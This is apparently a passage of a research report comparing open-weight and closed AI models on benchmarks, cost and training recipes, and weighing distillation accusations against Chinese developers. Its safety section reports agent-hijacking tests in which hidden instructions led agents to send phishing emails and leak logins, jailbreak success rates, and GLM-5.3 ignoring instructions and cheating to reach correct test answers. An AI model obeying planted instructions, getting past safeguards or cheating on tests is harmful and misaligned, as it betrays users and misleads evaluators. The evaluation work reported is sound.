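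The low costs suggest that most of the models did little reasoning. At the listed prices, Sonnet could have averaged at most 690 tokens per decision and GLM-5.1 about 590, even if the entire bill was for output. The results therefore show how these models perform when they answer almost immediately. The order could be different at full effort.

### Near-ties in software and security work

Open-weight models have also come close to the top score on long software projects. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second on FrontierSWE, with a dominance score of 78%, behind Claude Fable 5 at 88%. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, credits the test to an outside company, Proximal, which makes the score more credible than one from Z.ai's own run. GLM-5.3 ran in Claude Code, and its result might differ in another scaffold.

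In cyber security, models that score about the same on one task can differ widely on another. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher on CyberGym, which tests finding security flaws, by 84.5% to 83.8%, but was well behind on ExploitBench, which tests building attacks. In a separate timed test of attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 completed 181. After six hours the totals were 130 and 247, so the extra time helped Mythos 5 more. Z.ai had no incentive to exaggerate how far its own model was behind.

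### The cost of a correct answer

If two models have the same score, a user may still strongly prefer the one that is cheaper or faster. Wrong answers also cost money, because someone has to find them. Suppose each answer costs $c$ to generate and $v$ to check, and a share $p$ of the answers are correct. The cost per correct answer is then

$$\text{cost per correct answer} = \frac{c + v}{p}$$

In the oncology study, each decision cost an average of about 1.03 cents with Sonnet and 0.19 cents with GLM-5.1. If checking were free, a correct guideline decision would cost 2.8 cents with Sonnet and 0.6 cents with GLM-5.1. But if a doctor charges $1 to check each decision, a correct one costs $2.72 with Sonnet and $3.08 with GLM-5.1. The two models cost the same when a check costs about 6 cents. GLM-5.1's low price is therefore a large advantage when a program can check the answers, but it hardly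 matters when an expert has to check them.

The price per token doesn't reliably predict the price of a task, because some models write far more tokens than others. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest output price in the oncology study, $0.87 per million tokens, compared with $2.30 for GLM-5. But its run cost five times as much as GLM-5's, so it must have written more than ten times as many tokens. V4 Pro also scored lower than GLM-5.

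Prices for the same open-weight model can also differ. CAISI's spring 2026 cost comparison used DeepSeek's own price for V4 Pro, $3.48 per million output tokens. That is four times the price in the oncology study, which used the intermediary service OpenRouter.

CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model that performed about as well on public tests without costing much more per token. CAISI averaged the cost over tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the cost of failed tasks. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. But in September 2025, CAISI had found that one US model from an earlier generation cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance.

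Agents reread so much text that the discount for stored ("cached") input can determine which model is cheaper. The table gives the prices per million tokens that CAISI used.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

An agent might write 400,000 tokens, read one million new tokens and reread a total of 14 million tokens of earlier text. If the service charges the cached price for all the rereading, the task costs $3.34 with V4 Pro and $3.60 with GPT-5.4 mini. Without caching, it costs $27.49 with V4 Pro and $13.05 with GPT-5.4 mini. Caching therefore determines whether V4 Pro is slightly cheaper or more than twice as expensive, even though it doesn't change the model's answers.

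Speed is harder to compare because it depends on who runs the model and on what hardware. BioStudyBench counts a run that exceeds 90 minutes as a failure, so a slow service could lower a model's score. GLM-5.3 took about 50% more turns than Astra on this benchmark. If each turn takes the same time, a GLM-5.3 user would wait about 50% longer for a result that is less likely to be right.

### Evidence from use

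People's willingness to use a model for paid work is a different kind of evidence from a test score. Cloutier and colleagues write that "no one actually used R1" for economically valuable work, although its scores were close to o1's. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that produced most of Anthropic's revenue growth. These are industry analysts' judgments, not survey results, and the remark about R1 is surely too sweeping if taken literally. But it fits R1's known weakness at using tools, which much paid work requires.

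Adoption figures show strong demand for open-weight models but are weaker evidence of their quality. CAISI reported in 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January. A download may lead to heavy commercial use or none. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The two figures are almost five months apart, in a fast-growing market. Token counts also exaggerate the use of models that write long chains of thought.

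Price alone could explain much of this demand. If the work is easy and the savings are large, a company may knowingly choose a slightly worse model. Cloutier and colleagues attribute their preference for Claude Fable 5 over K3 partly to the products Anthropic built around Fable, such as Claude Code. Customers often choose between complete products, while most benchmark claims are about the model.

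### Hijacked agents and refused requests

Capability scores don't measure whether a model resists manipulation or refuses dangerous requests. One risk is agent hijacking, which CAISI describes as an attack that hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email or a website. The agent may then follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that agents based on R1's May version were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading US models to follow instructions meant to hijack them. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' login details. When CAISI made overtly malicious requests using a common technique for getting past refusals, R1's May version complied with 94% of them and the US models with 8%. Epoch AI's index puts this version of R1 level with o1 in capability, so a model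 can reach o1's level and still be very easy to misuse. CAISI didn't test o1, so the results don't show how the two would have differed in safety.

GLM-5.2 did considerably better in 2026. In CAISI's private test of agent hijacking, none of the publicly known attacks succeeded against it. The test covered four malicious tasks, with the instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed US models. This second test covered only one malicious task, with five runs, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

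GLM-5.2's refusals depended on the subject and wording of the request. It refused most of 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks. It never refused on ten tasks that involved developing attacks but had no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than the US models. CAISI measured how willing the models were to answer and how much detail they gave, but did not check whether the answers were accurate.

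The configurations differed because CAISI tested each model as people would normally run it. The closed models had their developers' filters switched on, while the open-weight models had no extra filters, though a company that offers GLM-5.2 as a service could add some. CAISI measured the high cyber scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with the filters off, so those scores are for versions the public can't use, whereas anyone can download the version of GLM-5.2 that CAISI scored.

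CAISI warns that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards, no matter how well they resist manipulation through prompts. CAISI's results are therefore a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

Newer open-weight models have had similar problems. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber tasks. Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios. After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attempts failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic, which published the work, competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in the comparison.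 The researchers acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help people defend their systems.

AsiaOne reports that the security firm Irregular also found GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignoring instructions in tests separate from the simulated attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) links this behaviour to correct answers in tests. A benchmark that checks only the final answer would count a correct answer reached by cheating as a success. To prevent cheating in its own ExploitBench run, Z.ai limited the websites the agent could reach.

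## Rebuilding the models from published recipes

A group that trains its own model to reach a given score learns something about what that score requires. Since late 2024, several groups have tried to match the scores of o1-preview and R1, most of them by distilling a stronger model's solutions into an existing open-weight model. They had some reason to expect failure, because an earlier attempt to copy ChatGPT this way had gone badly.

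### The warning from 2023

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether open models could catch up with ChatGPT by training on its answers. They gathered public conversations with ChatGPT and fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens. Crowd workers then compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal or better.

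On tests with known answers, however, the imitation models did no better than their base models on general knowledge, factual questions and programming, and sometimes did worse. Adding more conversations didn't help. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy layout but not its knowledge. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model each explained how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. The answers looked alike, but ChatGPT's was mostly correct and the imitation model's was completely wrong.

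Imitation did work for narrow tasks. Training on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers about Wikipedia facts brought a model close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that kind of question. Gudibande and colleagues also found that a better base model improved results far more than extra imitation data did.

### What reasoning data changed

A chain of thought gives a student model much more to learn from than a finished answer, because it includes the checks, corrections and changes of approach. With mathematics and code, developers can also discard solutions that fail. The base models had also improved. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that Meta trained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, but used 3.7 trillion for Llama 3's mathematical reasoning alone.

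The target had also become narrower. Training a model on competition mathematics and testing it on AIME is more like the Wikipedia experiment than the attempt to copy ChatGPT in general, so success on AIME doesn't contradict the 2023 study.

In November 2024, Huang, Zou and colleagues had an early success by distilling o1 itself, which they reported in *O1 Replication Journey*. OpenAI hides o1's chain of thought, so they designed prompts that made it write long solutions in its visible answers. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B, first on existing solutions that GPT-4o mini had rewritten in detailed steps, then on tens of thousands of o1's solutions. The resulting model solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. It scored 87.2% on MATH-500, compared with 85.5% for o1-preview.

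A lead of one AIME problem could easily be due to chance, so the result supports at most a tie with o1-preview in mathematics. The label on the results suggests that the teacher was o1-mini, and if so, the student was still far behind it.

In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a general-purpose Qwen model on 10,750 pairs of questions and answers, half of them translated into Chinese. The model's scores on two sets of general questions rose by 6 and 10 points. Its accuracy on SimpleQA barely changed, from 10.6% to 10.4%, and on a Chinese test of factual accuracy it fell from 69.1% to 62.7%. This is close to the pattern of 2023, when answers were rated better but knowledge did not improve. The model did, however, become less likely to go along with false claims in a question.

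Huang and colleagues then criticised the method they had used. They argued that laboratories were distilling o1 without saying so, which made it hard to tell who had made real technical progress. They also warned that a student model can't outperform its teacher, and that young researchers would learn to copy models instead of solving problems from first principles. Their own paper isn't fully transparent either, because they withheld some details of the distillation, citing OpenAI's terms of use.

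### A few thousand examples, or fewer

The next attempts used much less data and a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, promised an "O1 preview model within $450" in its January 2025 post *Sky-T1*. The team generated solutions with QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. It discarded the wrong ones, had GPT-4o mini rewrite the rest in a consistent format and kept 17,000 examples. Training took 19 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

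Sky-T1 scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, and o1-preview scored 40.0%. The two were also close on MATH-500 and on the medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems. But on GPQA Diamond, Sky-T1 scored 56.8% and o1-preview scored 75.2%. The claim that Sky-T1 is "on par" with o1-preview therefore holds for mathematics and most of the coding test, but not for science.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) cut the training data to 1,000 examples. They started with 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a chain of thought for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, then sampled across 50 subjects, favouring long chains. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 GPU-hours.

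s1 scored 50.0% on AIME 2024. Budget forcing raised this to 56.7%, or two more problems. When the model is about to stop reasoning, this technique blocks the marker that ends the chain and adds the word "Wait", which often makes the model check its work. s1 also scored 93.0% on MATH-500, above o1-preview's 85.5%, but 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, well below o1-preview's 73.3%. A later version, s1.1, used R1 as the teacher instead of Gemini, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

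Ye and colleagues trained LIMO on only 817 examples. They filtered tens of millions of problems for difficulty and collected solutions from people, R1, one of R1's distilled models and Qwen models. They kept the best organised and most thoroughly checked solutions. LIMO scored 57.1% on AIME 2024, averaged over 16 attempts, and 94.8% on MATH-500. It scored 66.7% on GPQA, closer to o1-preview than s1 had come.

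The size of these gains depends on the baseline. Muennighoff and colleagues, who developed s1, report that the Qwen model scored 26.7% on AIME 2024 before fine-tuning, while Ye and colleagues, who developed LIMO, report 16.5%. s1 therefore gained 30 points by the first baseline but would have gained about 40 by the second. Scores on 30 questions vary widely between repeated runs of such models, so the order of s1 and LIMO doesn't show which is better.

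### Why so little data was enough

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the base model's original training already included large amounts of reasoning and that fine-tuning only activated the ability to reason. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that 1,000 examples reveal reasoning to be "latent in pretrained weights".

The best evidence for this comes from changing the base model. Ye and colleagues trained the older Qwen1.5-32B on the same 817 examples, and it scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 instead of 57.1%, and 60.4% on MATH-500 instead of 94.8%. The two base models have the same architecture and size, but Alibaba had trained the newer one on better data, especially in mathematics and code. The size of the base model also matters. Bespoke Labs trained two models on the same 17,000 R1 solutions, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 63.3% on AIME 2024 while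 the 7-billion-parameter model scored 14.3%.

The examples may partly "activate" memory, since Qwen2.5 models can recite many older test questions. Practice on similar problems may also have helped, since the question pools for s1 and LIMO both included past AIME problems, though Muennighoff and colleagues removed close copies of the test questions.

The student seems to learn mainly a way of working from the examples. s1 reports that only 53.6% of the solutions in its training set were correct, yet the model improved greatly. In LIMO's experiments, training on well-organised solutions with frequent checks gave AIME scores about 15 points higher than training on bare solutions to the same 500 problems. Copying a teacher's manner did not improve factual accuracy in 2023, but in mathematics, copying a habit of checking each step can lead to more correct answers.

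The claim that more data adds little is weaker. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 50.0% for the selected 1,000 under the same conditions. Muennighoff and colleagues call the gain insubstantial, but their 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 20. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, also built on Qwen2.5, was trained on 800,000 examples and scored 72.6%. A thousand good examples can evidently bring out much, but not all, of what a strong base model can do.

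### Larger public datasets

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments to find the best way to build a public dataset for distillation. The experiments varied one choice at a time, and each trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples. The project's 7-billion-parameter models improved steadily as the datasets grew.

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
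|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% | 31.8% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% | 44.1% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% | 47.0% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% | 53.7% |

The amount of data can't explain the whole improvement, because the sources and the teacher also changed. The last step increased the data by only a fifth but raised the AIME 2025 score by almost 15 points. OpenThinker3 was trained on solutions from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which was a better teacher than R1 even though it scored lower on the target benchmarks. Including several solutions to each question helped, but filtering out doubtful answers brought no significant gain, which is consistent with s1's success after training on many wrong solutions.

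Guha and colleagues held back some tests, including AIME 2025, until their experiments were over. OpenThinker3 beat DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model by 15.3 points on AIME 2025, and that lead probably doesn't come from tuning to the test. The advertised 20.5-point lead on GPQA Diamond is much less convincing because it relies on a score of 33.2% for DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek reported 49.1%, which would reduce the lead to 4.6 points.

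The project's next paper, *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), shows how narrow these skills are. It compares models on nine tests, mainly of agent work. OpenThinker3-7B averaged 0.6% and scored no more than 2.7% on any test. DeepSeek's distilled model averaged 0.5%.

### How far Open-R1 got

The most direct attempt to rebuild R1 came from Hugging Face, the company behind the main site for sharing open models. Its January 2025 launch post, Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, complained that DeepSeek had not released its training code or explained how it put together its reasoning data. Hugging Face's *Open R1*, the project's page, set out three steps:

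1. Rebuild R1's distilled models by collecting solutions from R1.
2. Rebuild R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, which would probably require large new datasets.
3. Go from a base model to a finished reasoning model through several stages of training, as DeepSeek had.

On May 26, 2025, Hugging Face announced that it had completed the first step. It published 350,000 checked R1 solutions and used them to train OpenR1-Distill-7B. According to Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, the model started from a variant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B altered to handle longer texts. DeepSeek had used the same base for its own distilled model. Hugging Face compared the two models' scores in percent.

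| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Distill-7B | 52.7 | 89.0 | 52.8 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 7B | 51.3 | 93.5 | 52.4 | 37.4 |

The replication succeeded except on MATH-500, where it scored 4.5 points lower. It shows that people outside DeepSeek can build roughly the same small model from the published description, using less than half as many examples.

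There is no sign that Hugging Face completed the other two steps. In May 2026 its page still described the project as a work in progress, and the newest announcement was a year old. A snapshot with no clear date from Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks software projects, showed that the code had last changed seven months earlier. Hugging Face did release a script for training with GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1, so outsiders have a tool for the second step but not a finished reproduction of R1-Zero.

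The project also produced a counterexample to the warning that student models can't beat their teachers. Hugging Face collected 100,000 R1 solutions to programming-contest problems and reported that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on them could outperform R1 on a set of olympiad problems. Hugging Face built that test itself, and programming contests are a narrow field, but the result suggests that a student trained intensively on one skill can outperform a much larger general-purpose teacher at it.

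### The attempts side by side

The table lists the main attempts, with AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond scores in percent. Costs cover only the final training run, and a dash means there is no headline figure.

| Model | Base model | Examples | Teacher | Cost | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | tens of thousands | o1 or o1-mini | – | 43.3 | – |
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | about $450 | 43.3 | 56.8 |
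| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | Gemini Flash Thinking | 7 GPU-hours | 56.7 | 59.6 |
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 | R1, other models and people | – | 57.1 | 66.7 |
| OpenThinker3 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.2 million | QwQ-32B | – | 69.0 | 53.7 |
| OpenR1-Distill | Qwen2.5-Math-7B variant | 350,000 | R1 | – | 52.7 | 52.8 |
| o1-preview | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | – | 44.6 | 73.3 |

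All six replications start from a Qwen2.5 model. They match or beat o1-preview on AIME, but all those with a GPQA score trail it by at least 6 points on that test. GPQA requires scientific knowledge as well as reasoning, and a few thousand worked solutions can't supply much of that knowledge.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek compared the two main ways to build a reasoning model, using Qwen2.5-32B as the base for both. It trained one version with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science questions for more than 10,000 steps. The other version is its distilled 32B model. The scores, in percent, come from the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

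| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scored higher on every benchmark, by almost 26 points on AIME. One reason is that in reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from hard problems it never solves. R1 has 671 billion parameters and can solve some of these problems, so its solutions show the smaller model steps it would rarely or never have found alone.

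Distillation also gives the student far more detailed feedback than reinforcement learning does. The reinforcement learning run produced over 5 million answers, at 512 per step, and each received a reward based mainly on whether it was right. The distillation set has 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total, and the student is trained to predict each token.

The comparison doesn't show that distillation is cheaper overall, because DeepSeek had to train R1 first. It also covers only one reinforcement learning run, and better settings might have narrowed the gap. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

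DeepSeek also tested whether reinforcement learning works on a base model that was never trained on a reasoning model's output. It used Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1-preview. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own chat version. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce sizeable gains without training on o1's output, at least up to these modest scores.

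### Similar scores from different training

Three of these models score within one AIME problem of o1-preview's 44.6%. Huang and colleagues trained theirs on solutions from OpenAI's models, NovaSky used solutions from QwQ, and DeepSeek trained its 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning without a teacher. If such different methods lead to similar scores, we can't tell from the score which one OpenAI used for o1.

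Outsiders had little information about how o1 worked, so their early attempts to recreate it relied on guesses. Before turning to distillation, Huang and colleagues tried to reproduce o1's long solutions with tree search, which explores many possible next steps and keeps the promising ones. DeepSeek also tried a form of tree search, along with a reward model that judged individual steps. It abandoned both for R1 because the search was hard to scale and the step-by-step rewards were unreliable and required a lot of computation. OpenAI may have had more success with either method.

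### What the quoted costs leave out

The cost of a distilled model has several parts:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{base}} + C_{\text{teacher}} + C_{\text{data}} + C_{\text{experiments}} + C_{\text{final run}}$$

NovaSky's $450 covers only the final training run, which took 152 GPU-hours at about $3 each. It excludes the cost of Alibaba's training of the base model and the teacher, and of generating and rewriting the solutions. At the same hourly rate, s1's final run cost about $21. But Muennighoff and colleagues had Gemini write 59,000 solutions to find the 1,000 they used, and their comparison run on the full set took another 394 GPU-hours.

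Experiments to develop a recipe can require more training than the final run. If Guha and colleagues trained on 31,600 examples in each of 1,000 experiments, they used 31.6 million examples in total, about 26 times as many as in their final dataset. Other groups can now use the finished recipe without repeating those experiments.

The $450 figure is a fair estimate of the extra training cost for someone who can download the base model and the teacher model for free. It is misleading as an estimate of the cost of creating o1-preview's abilities from scratch, or as evidence that OpenAI overspent.

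DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for R1 is also incomplete, on a larger scale. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, it covers R1-Zero ($202,000), the fine-tuning data ($10,000) and R1 itself ($82,000), but not the base model, earlier experiments on a smaller model or staff. Training the base model took roughly six calculations per active parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations for 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. If each GPU managed 400 trillion useful calculations per second, this would have taken around 2.3 million GPU-hours and cost $4.6 million at the same rate, more than 15 times the figure for R1.

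### What DeepSeek disclosed about R1

*DeepSeek-R1* describes four stages of training. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand worked examples, called cold-start data, and then applied reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate a much larger set of solutions and kept the correct ones. It then fine-tuned on these solutions together with general material such as writing tasks. A final round of reinforcement learning covered helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

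The *Nature* supplement gives many of the details that Hugging Face found missing in January 2025. The cold-start examples came from R1-Zero's correct solutions. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. R1 tends to write its reasoning as "I" because of this step. DeepSeek says the style reflects the company's own design choices and warns that it may lead users to trust the model too much.

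| Part of the recipe | Disclosed | Missing from DeepSeek's list of releases |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | size, number of training tokens, types of source | training data |
| Cold-start data | method, prompts, approximate number of examples | the full set |
| Reinforcement learning data | number and type of questions in each subject | the full set, the reward models |
| Fine-tuning data | 804,745 examples, with counts and average lengths by subject | the full set |
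| Settings | learning rates, batch sizes, number of GPUs and hours | training code |
| Results by stage | scores for each intermediate version | weights of the intermediate versions |

DeepSeek released R1, R1-Zero, the six distilled models, the code for running them and a sample of the data. The supplement also includes a few complete training examples. Sky-T1 and s1 are more open, because their developers published all the fine-tuning data and the code along with the weights. But both depend on a Qwen base model and on a teacher model whose training their developers didn't control, so even they can't be reproduced from scratch.

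Outsiders can test the final R1 models, and Hugging Face has shown that the distillation step works. Outsiders can also try the published reinforcement learning method on other models and data. But they can't repeat DeepSeek's measurements of the intermediate versions without those versions' weights. DeepSeek reports that accuracy on hard LiveCodeBench problems rose from 23.2% after the first stage to 30.4%, 33.2% and finally 34.4%, which suggests that the first round of reinforcement learning contributed the most after the cold start.

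Repeating the full training, including R1-Zero, would take about 12 days on DeepSeek's 512 GPUs and would still require new training data. If the new model scored lower than R1, the cause could be the data, the code or a mistake in the published description. An equal score would show that the method works, but not that DeepSeek's own data contained only what the company says.

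## Evidence on whether a model was trained on a rival's outputs

A benchmark score doesn't show how a developer trained its model, so anyone who claims that an open-weight model was distilled from a closed rival, meaning trained on its outputs, needs other evidence. American companies and officials have made this claim about DeepSeek since January 2025, and about Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Z.ai and others in 2026. They object to distillation without the rival's permission. Distillation itself is common practice. Closed laboratories distil their own models into cheaper ones, and many researchers have openly distilled other developers' models.

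An accusation of this kind can contain three claims: that a developer collected a rival's outputs, that it trained on them, and that they account for much of its model's performance. The accusers have published a good deal about the first claim, less about the second and very little about the third.

### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation nine days after R1's release. Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had seen evidence of the practice, which breaches its terms of service. Data Center Dynamics relayed a Bloomberg report that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed large amounts of data leaving through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024 and believed the accounts were linked to DeepSeek. The dates are consistent with this, since o1-preview was available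 by then and R1 came out in January, but OpenAI offered no proof.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, repeated the charge the same week and said that OpenAI had the evidence (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*). By April 2026, Mahmood, a witness before the House committee on China, was stating as fact in written testimony that DeepSeek carried out a distillation attack to create R1. His testimony cites a DeepSeek paper on the use of external data, but such data can come from many places, so its use doesn't show that OpenAI's models generated any of it.

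OpenAI made a second accusation against DeepSeek in a letter to the same committee on February 12, 2026. It said DeepSeek was using increasingly sophisticated methods to extract results from American models and train R1's successor, according to Bloomberg's account in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. This adds little to the evidence about R1 because it concerns later models.

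### DeepSeek's reply and the innocent route

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers denied the charge to *Nature*'s referees, saying that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model had learned from the web and so would have taken in whatever AI-generated text was already there.

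A model can learn from a rival's outputs without its developer intending it. People post chatbot answers on forums, blogs and homework sites, a developer's crawler collects the pages, and the next model trains on them. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* acknowledges that the base model may have acquired knowledge from other powerful models indirectly this way. It adds that DeepSeek did not intentionally include OpenAI-generated text in the "cooldown", the final phase of the base model's training. Developers tend to save their best material for that phase, and deliberately choosing OpenAI's answers for it would have amounted to distillation.

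Accidental training on OpenAI outputs found on the web can explain only some kinds of resemblance. The base model's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so any OpenAI answers in its training data should have come from older chat models. The model could have learned facts, phrasing and worked solutions from those answers, but not o1's way of reasoning. Even after the release, few web pages could have contained o1's chain of thought, because OpenAI hid it.

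DeepSeek's denial covers only reasoning examples, but R1 also learned from general material that DeepSeek had prepared for its V3 chat model. Outsiders can't check the denial because DeepSeek hasn't published the training data.

Two specialists nevertheless found DeepSeek's rebuttal credible. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that it was as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without OpenAI's examples. DeepSeek could still have used those examples even if it didn't need them. Hugging Face's own project couldn't settle the question either, because it had completed only the distillation step, which starts from R1's solutions.

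R1-Zero is better evidence, because it matched o1 on GPQA Diamond and DeepSeek says it trained the model without example solutions. If that account is accurate, copied chains of thought did not contribute to the score. Anyone can download R1-Zero and repeat the test, but the weights don't prove how DeepSeek trained it.

### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic published the most detailed accusations in February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of extracting Claude's capabilities to improve their own models. Anthropic counted more than 150,000 exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) from DeepSeek, 3.4 million from Moonshot and 13 million from MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

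Anthropic later accused Alibaba, citing 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 accounts in six weeks, according to CyberScoop. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February and gave counts for five of them. The daily averages in the table are the report's totals divided by the length of each period.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
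|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the developers. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate is more than three times Moonshot's.

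Not every exchange corresponds to a training example. Anthropic says that Z.ai used most of its traffic over one ten-day period to clean up reasoning text it had already collected. In some of the exchanges in the February report, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which would produce rewards for reinforcement learning. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research software. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges.

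### How far account records go

The records are good evidence that somebody collected Claude's outputs on a large scale, but it is harder to establish who did. In February Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence by matching IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. It said it had traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

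Links to named employees are much stronger evidence than an internet address, which many customers can share. In September Anthropic found that one pool of accounts it had associated with Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Assigning every request in that pool to Alibaba would have overstated Alibaba's total and missed the other two companies. Anthropic's reports describe its findings but don't include the underlying data, so readers have to trust that it matched requests to the right companies.

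A company's purpose is easier to infer from the pattern of its requests than from their number. Piyush Sharma, who runs an AI security company, told CyberScoop that the volume of Alibaba's requests made it clear that the goal was replication. But a company with thousands of programmers might also generate millions of exchanges in its ordinary work. Ordinary work would be a less plausible explanation for tens of thousands of near-identical requests for written-out reasoning.

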